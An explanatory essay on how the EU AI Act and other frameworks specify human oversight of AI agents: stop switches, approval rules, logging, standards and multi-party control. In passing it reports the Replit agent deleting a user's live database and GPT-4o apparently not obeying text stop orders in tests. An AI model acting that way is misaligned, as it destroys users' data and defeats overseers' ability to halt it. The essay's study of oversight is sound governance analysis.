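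Some systems may remain outside the rules for longer. According to the draft guidelines, the Act's rules apply to systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For agents already on the market, whether the rules apply depends largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should, since Princeton's results suggest that even a new scaffold can double a model's accuracy.

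### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 lists five abilities that a system's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must give the people who oversee it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so each one is open to argument. The table also lists related duties and suggested evidence of compliance.

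| Duty | Evidence that would show compliance | Does the law set a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Overseers can forecast which cases it will get wrong, and they notice planted faults | No |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | How often overseers accept planted wrong outputs, compared with their error rate unaided | No |
| Interpret outputs correctly | Overseers predict outputs for changed cases better with the system's explanations than without | No |
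| Disregard, override or reverse outputs | Trials that check whether a rejected output still took effect | No |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Stops at random moments, with the slowest halt and the state of the records afterwards | No |
| Keep automatic logs (Articles 12 and 26) | An outsider can reconstruct an incident from the logs | Deployers must keep them for at least six months |
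| Inform deployers (Article 13) | Overseers can answer questions about the system's limits from the instructions | No |
| Be accurate and robust (Article 15) | The deployer gets similar results on its own cases | No, but the provider must declare its accuracy |

#### Limits and accuracy

Article 13 requires the provider to state the accuracy a deployer can expect, the metrics behind it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. If Agents A and B were high-risk, A's provider would have to disclose that A fails on foreign orders once the provider knew about it. B's provider could report only its 80% accuracy, because B's failures follow no pattern.

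Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, which seems to mean that their accuracy must hold up over time. B could comply by staying at 80% accuracy every month, even though it may treat the same request differently on each run. A provider could show that its system is also consistent between runs by repeating each case several times and declaring outcome consistency alongside accuracy.

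The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests. The checklist helps an inspector find missing paperwork, but a provider can tick both items even if the results were very poor.

#### Over-reliance and interpretation

The Act requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to trust the system too much, which it calls automation bias. This is a weak duty, because a warning on the screen might make an overseer aware of the tendency without changing what she does.

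A tester could instead measure behaviour by giving managers 40 applications on which the hiring agent's recommendation is wrong. Suppose the managers accept 24 of these recommendations, while similar managers working without the agent make eight mistakes on the same applications. The agent has then raised the error rate on these cases from 20% to 60%. The tester also has to include applications that the agent judges correctly, to identify managers who reject every recommendation.

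Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, but Article 13 requires information about the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The counterfactual test of explanations would be good evidence here, for example by adding two years of experience to a rejected applicant's application.

#### Overriding and stopping

Overriding an agent is harder than overriding a system that only gives advice, because the agent may already have acted. For example, a hiring manager who disagrees with an agent's decision can't take back a rejection it has already sent. Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to reversing a system's output, but it isn't clear how far that covers the output's effects. The provider could have the agent hold each rejection for a day, so that managers have time to override it. A tester could then ask managers to override 100 held rejections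 and count how many are still sent.

The fifth ability is to intervene in the system or halt it "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. The law sets no time limit and doesn't define a safe state. If the hiring agent stops after rejecting half the applicants, the others may never get an answer. Text orders like the ones GPT-4o didn't follow in Munirathinam's tests would be poor evidence of compliance. A switch in the scaffold would be better, provided testers also check what state it leaves the applications in.

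#### Logs and people

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but for most systems it describes only the purpose of the logs, not their contents. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a police database, the logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the result.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. A log might record that a manager approved a rejection, but not that she thought a colleague had already read the application. The paper proposes a minimum record of such interactions. Such a record would help after an incident, but a company would also have to decide how closely it is willing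 to monitor its staff.

Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It suggests that better evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. Even this shows only that someone was assigned to oversee the system, not that they would notice a bad decision. To test that, the deployer has to insert known bad decisions among those the reviewer checks.

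Article 14's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers can still miss most false matches if neither looks carefully. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If each reviewer independently missed false matches at that rate, both would miss about 75% of them.

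### The missing standards

Technical standards could make these duties more precise. Authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the law.

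Only one of these standards has since appeared. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October. The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so conforming to it is weak evidence that an agent will halt when a manager presses stop.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. DIN describes the oversight draft as written mainly for providers and not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to set one stopping time for all systems, and it probably shouldn't, because a hiring agent can safely take longer to halt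 than a moving machine.

The standard could instead require providers to measure and declare stopping time, as Article 15 does for accuracy. A buyer could then distinguish an agent that halted within two seconds in all of 300 trials from one whose provider had never tested it. The standard would also have to specify the test procedure, because providers would otherwise design their own trials.

These choices will matter a lot, and outsiders have had trouble following them. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't write the standards herself.

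### How other frameworks specify control

ISO/IEC's specification on controllability gives engineers more guidance than Article 14 because it describes control as a process. It covers how a controller observes the system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify that all this works.

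Suppose the manager takes over from the hiring agent while it is sending 40 rejections. A tester following this approach would check whether she can see which emails have been sent, whether the agent stops before she starts, and how long the handover takes. Some applicants will get two emails if both act as if they are in control, and some will get none if neither does. Article 14 covers the final halt but doesn't mention these steps. The specification isn't a harmonised standard, so conforming to it creates no legal presumption in the EU.

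In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, require human approval at important checkpoints such as irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the oversight works. The audit is valuable because it checks the reviewer's performance.

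Limiting approval to irreversible actions also reduces the reviewer's workload. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will need about eight approvals. Twenty such agents would need 160, enough to bring back the habit of clicking "approve".

#### Deterministic is not the same as predictable

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) suggests profiling each agent before deciding how to govern it. The profile includes predictability, which the Forum classes as deterministic or non-deterministic. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. The label is easy to apply, and a buyer can use it to judge whether the result of a single test run would repeat, but it is a poor guide to how well people can foresee what an agent will do.

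A refund agent could approve or refuse each request according to a hidden calculation on the order number, refusing half the orders. This agent is completely deterministic, yet a clerk who doesn't know the rule can do no better than forecast 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Agent B, whose failures are random, scores 0.16. Another agent might look up the order and the policy in a random sequence but always pay the correct refund. The clerk can predict every payment even though that agent is non-deterministic.

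Almost every agent built on a language model will get the same label, so the profile can't show whether an agent is steady or erratic. A more useful entry would give a measured result, such as outcome consistency over ten runs of each task, and name the observer whose forecasts the test used.

### Approval or the means to intervene

Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but apart from its rule on biometrics, it doesn't require anyone to approve a system's actions. Whether the law should also require approval depends partly on how people behave in practice.

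The Replit incident is a good argument for requiring human approval. An approval rule enforced by software would have made the agent wait until Lemkin came back. A stop button would not have saved his database, because he seems to have been away when the agent deleted it. Approval also comes before the damage, which matters when the damage can't be undone, and it leaves a record that an inspector can check. A company that only has the means to intervene can go for months without using them, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether anyone was watching.

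The argument against requiring human approval is that people may approve actions without scrutinizing them, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests. McClune (2026) makes the related point in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the human overseer needs a meaningful role. A law that measures oversight by the number of approvals could also discourage companies from using automated checks that catch more problems.

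Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that a reviewer who sees one action at a time can miss a violation spread over several. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. They propose that software outside the agent should evaluate a policy before every step:

chance of a violation = policy(agent, actions so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

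For example, the policy might assign a 1% chance of a violation when the hiring agent emails an outside recruiter, but 40% if the agent has just read applicants' medical records. The shop could allow the first email and send the second to a manager, noting that the agent had read the records. Requesting approval is then one of several responses the policy can trigger.

This is a sensible way to decide when to interrupt someone, but Kaptein and colleagues present only a concept, with no experiments. Two of them are affiliated with the company Kyvvu. The method also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the true chance in the first case is 20%, one in five of those emails breaks the rules, and the manager sees none of them. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating risk is an open problem.

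On balance, mandatory approval makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a live database. For routine actions, the means to intervene should be enough, provided somebody tests them. In both cases, regulators would learn more from a measured result, such as reviewers' detection rate or the time taken to stop the agent, than from knowing that a procedure exists.

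### Agents that belong to different organisations

All these rules are easiest to apply when one organisation controls everything. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when control is divided. They sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who governs | Example with the refund agent |
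|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | It works with the shop's own stock agent |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | It deals with a courier's agent on a marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | It negotiates with customers' personal agents on the internet |

In the first tier, the shop can stop both agents, read both logs and change both sets of instructions. In the second, it can stop only its own agent. If the refund agent has already asked the courier's agent to collect 500 coats, stopping the refund agent won't cancel the collection. The shop has to rely on the marketplace's rules, which might require the courier to accept cancellations within a set time. In the third tier, there may be no such rules, and the shop may not even know who runs the other agent.

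Reid and colleagues conclude that controls move progressively out of the deploying organisation's reach, towards shared agreements and public infrastructure. Their report is a framework, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen. It is useful in practice because it identifies who could act on each risk, and where no existing organisation can.

The measures of governability also have to change when a task passes through several organisations. Suppose there are ten, and each one's stop procedure works 99% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will stop only about 90% of the time. The time to halt also depends on the slowest participant, so a shop may record two seconds when it tests its own switch, even though the whole chain takes an hour to stop. To measure the whole chain, the participants would have to run joint trials and share logs with synchronised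 clocks, which competitors may refuse to do.

Predictability also declines, because an observer may have years of records about the refund agent but none about the next agent it interacts with. Agents can together violate a rule even when each stays within its own permissions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. If the advisory agent has read about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, the exchange can breach that restriction. A bank that runs both agents can compare their logs, but two separate banks would first need an agreement to do so.

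### When one party's control is another party's risk

The shop might welcome a switch that lets the courier stop the refund agent during a fraud, but it would not want the courier to use it in a dispute over fees. A similar conflict has reached the American courts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

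A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

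The government's argument has some force, whether or not the designation was justified. A developer that can change a model or restrict its use can correct a dangerous fault, but it can also interfere with an operation that its customer considers lawful and urgent. This ability makes the model more governable by Anthropic but less so by the Pentagon. But removing the developer's influence would leave the military as the only check on its own use of the model, and restrictions on surveillance exist partly to protect third parties.

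Giving both parties a stop switch prevents more dangerous runs but also ends more sound ones. Suppose each party independently fails to stop 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly stops 1% of sound ones. With two switches, only 4% of dangerous runs continue, but about 2% of sound runs are stopped. A shop would accept that trade-off for refunds, but a commander might not accept it for a system that intercepts missiles, where a wrongful stop could kill people.

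The power to stop an agent is also separate from the power to change it. A contract could let the developer offer a corrected model, the customer decide when to install it, and an independent body suspend uses that break the law. Testers would then have to check each party's powers separately, including whether the developer can install an update without the customer's consent.
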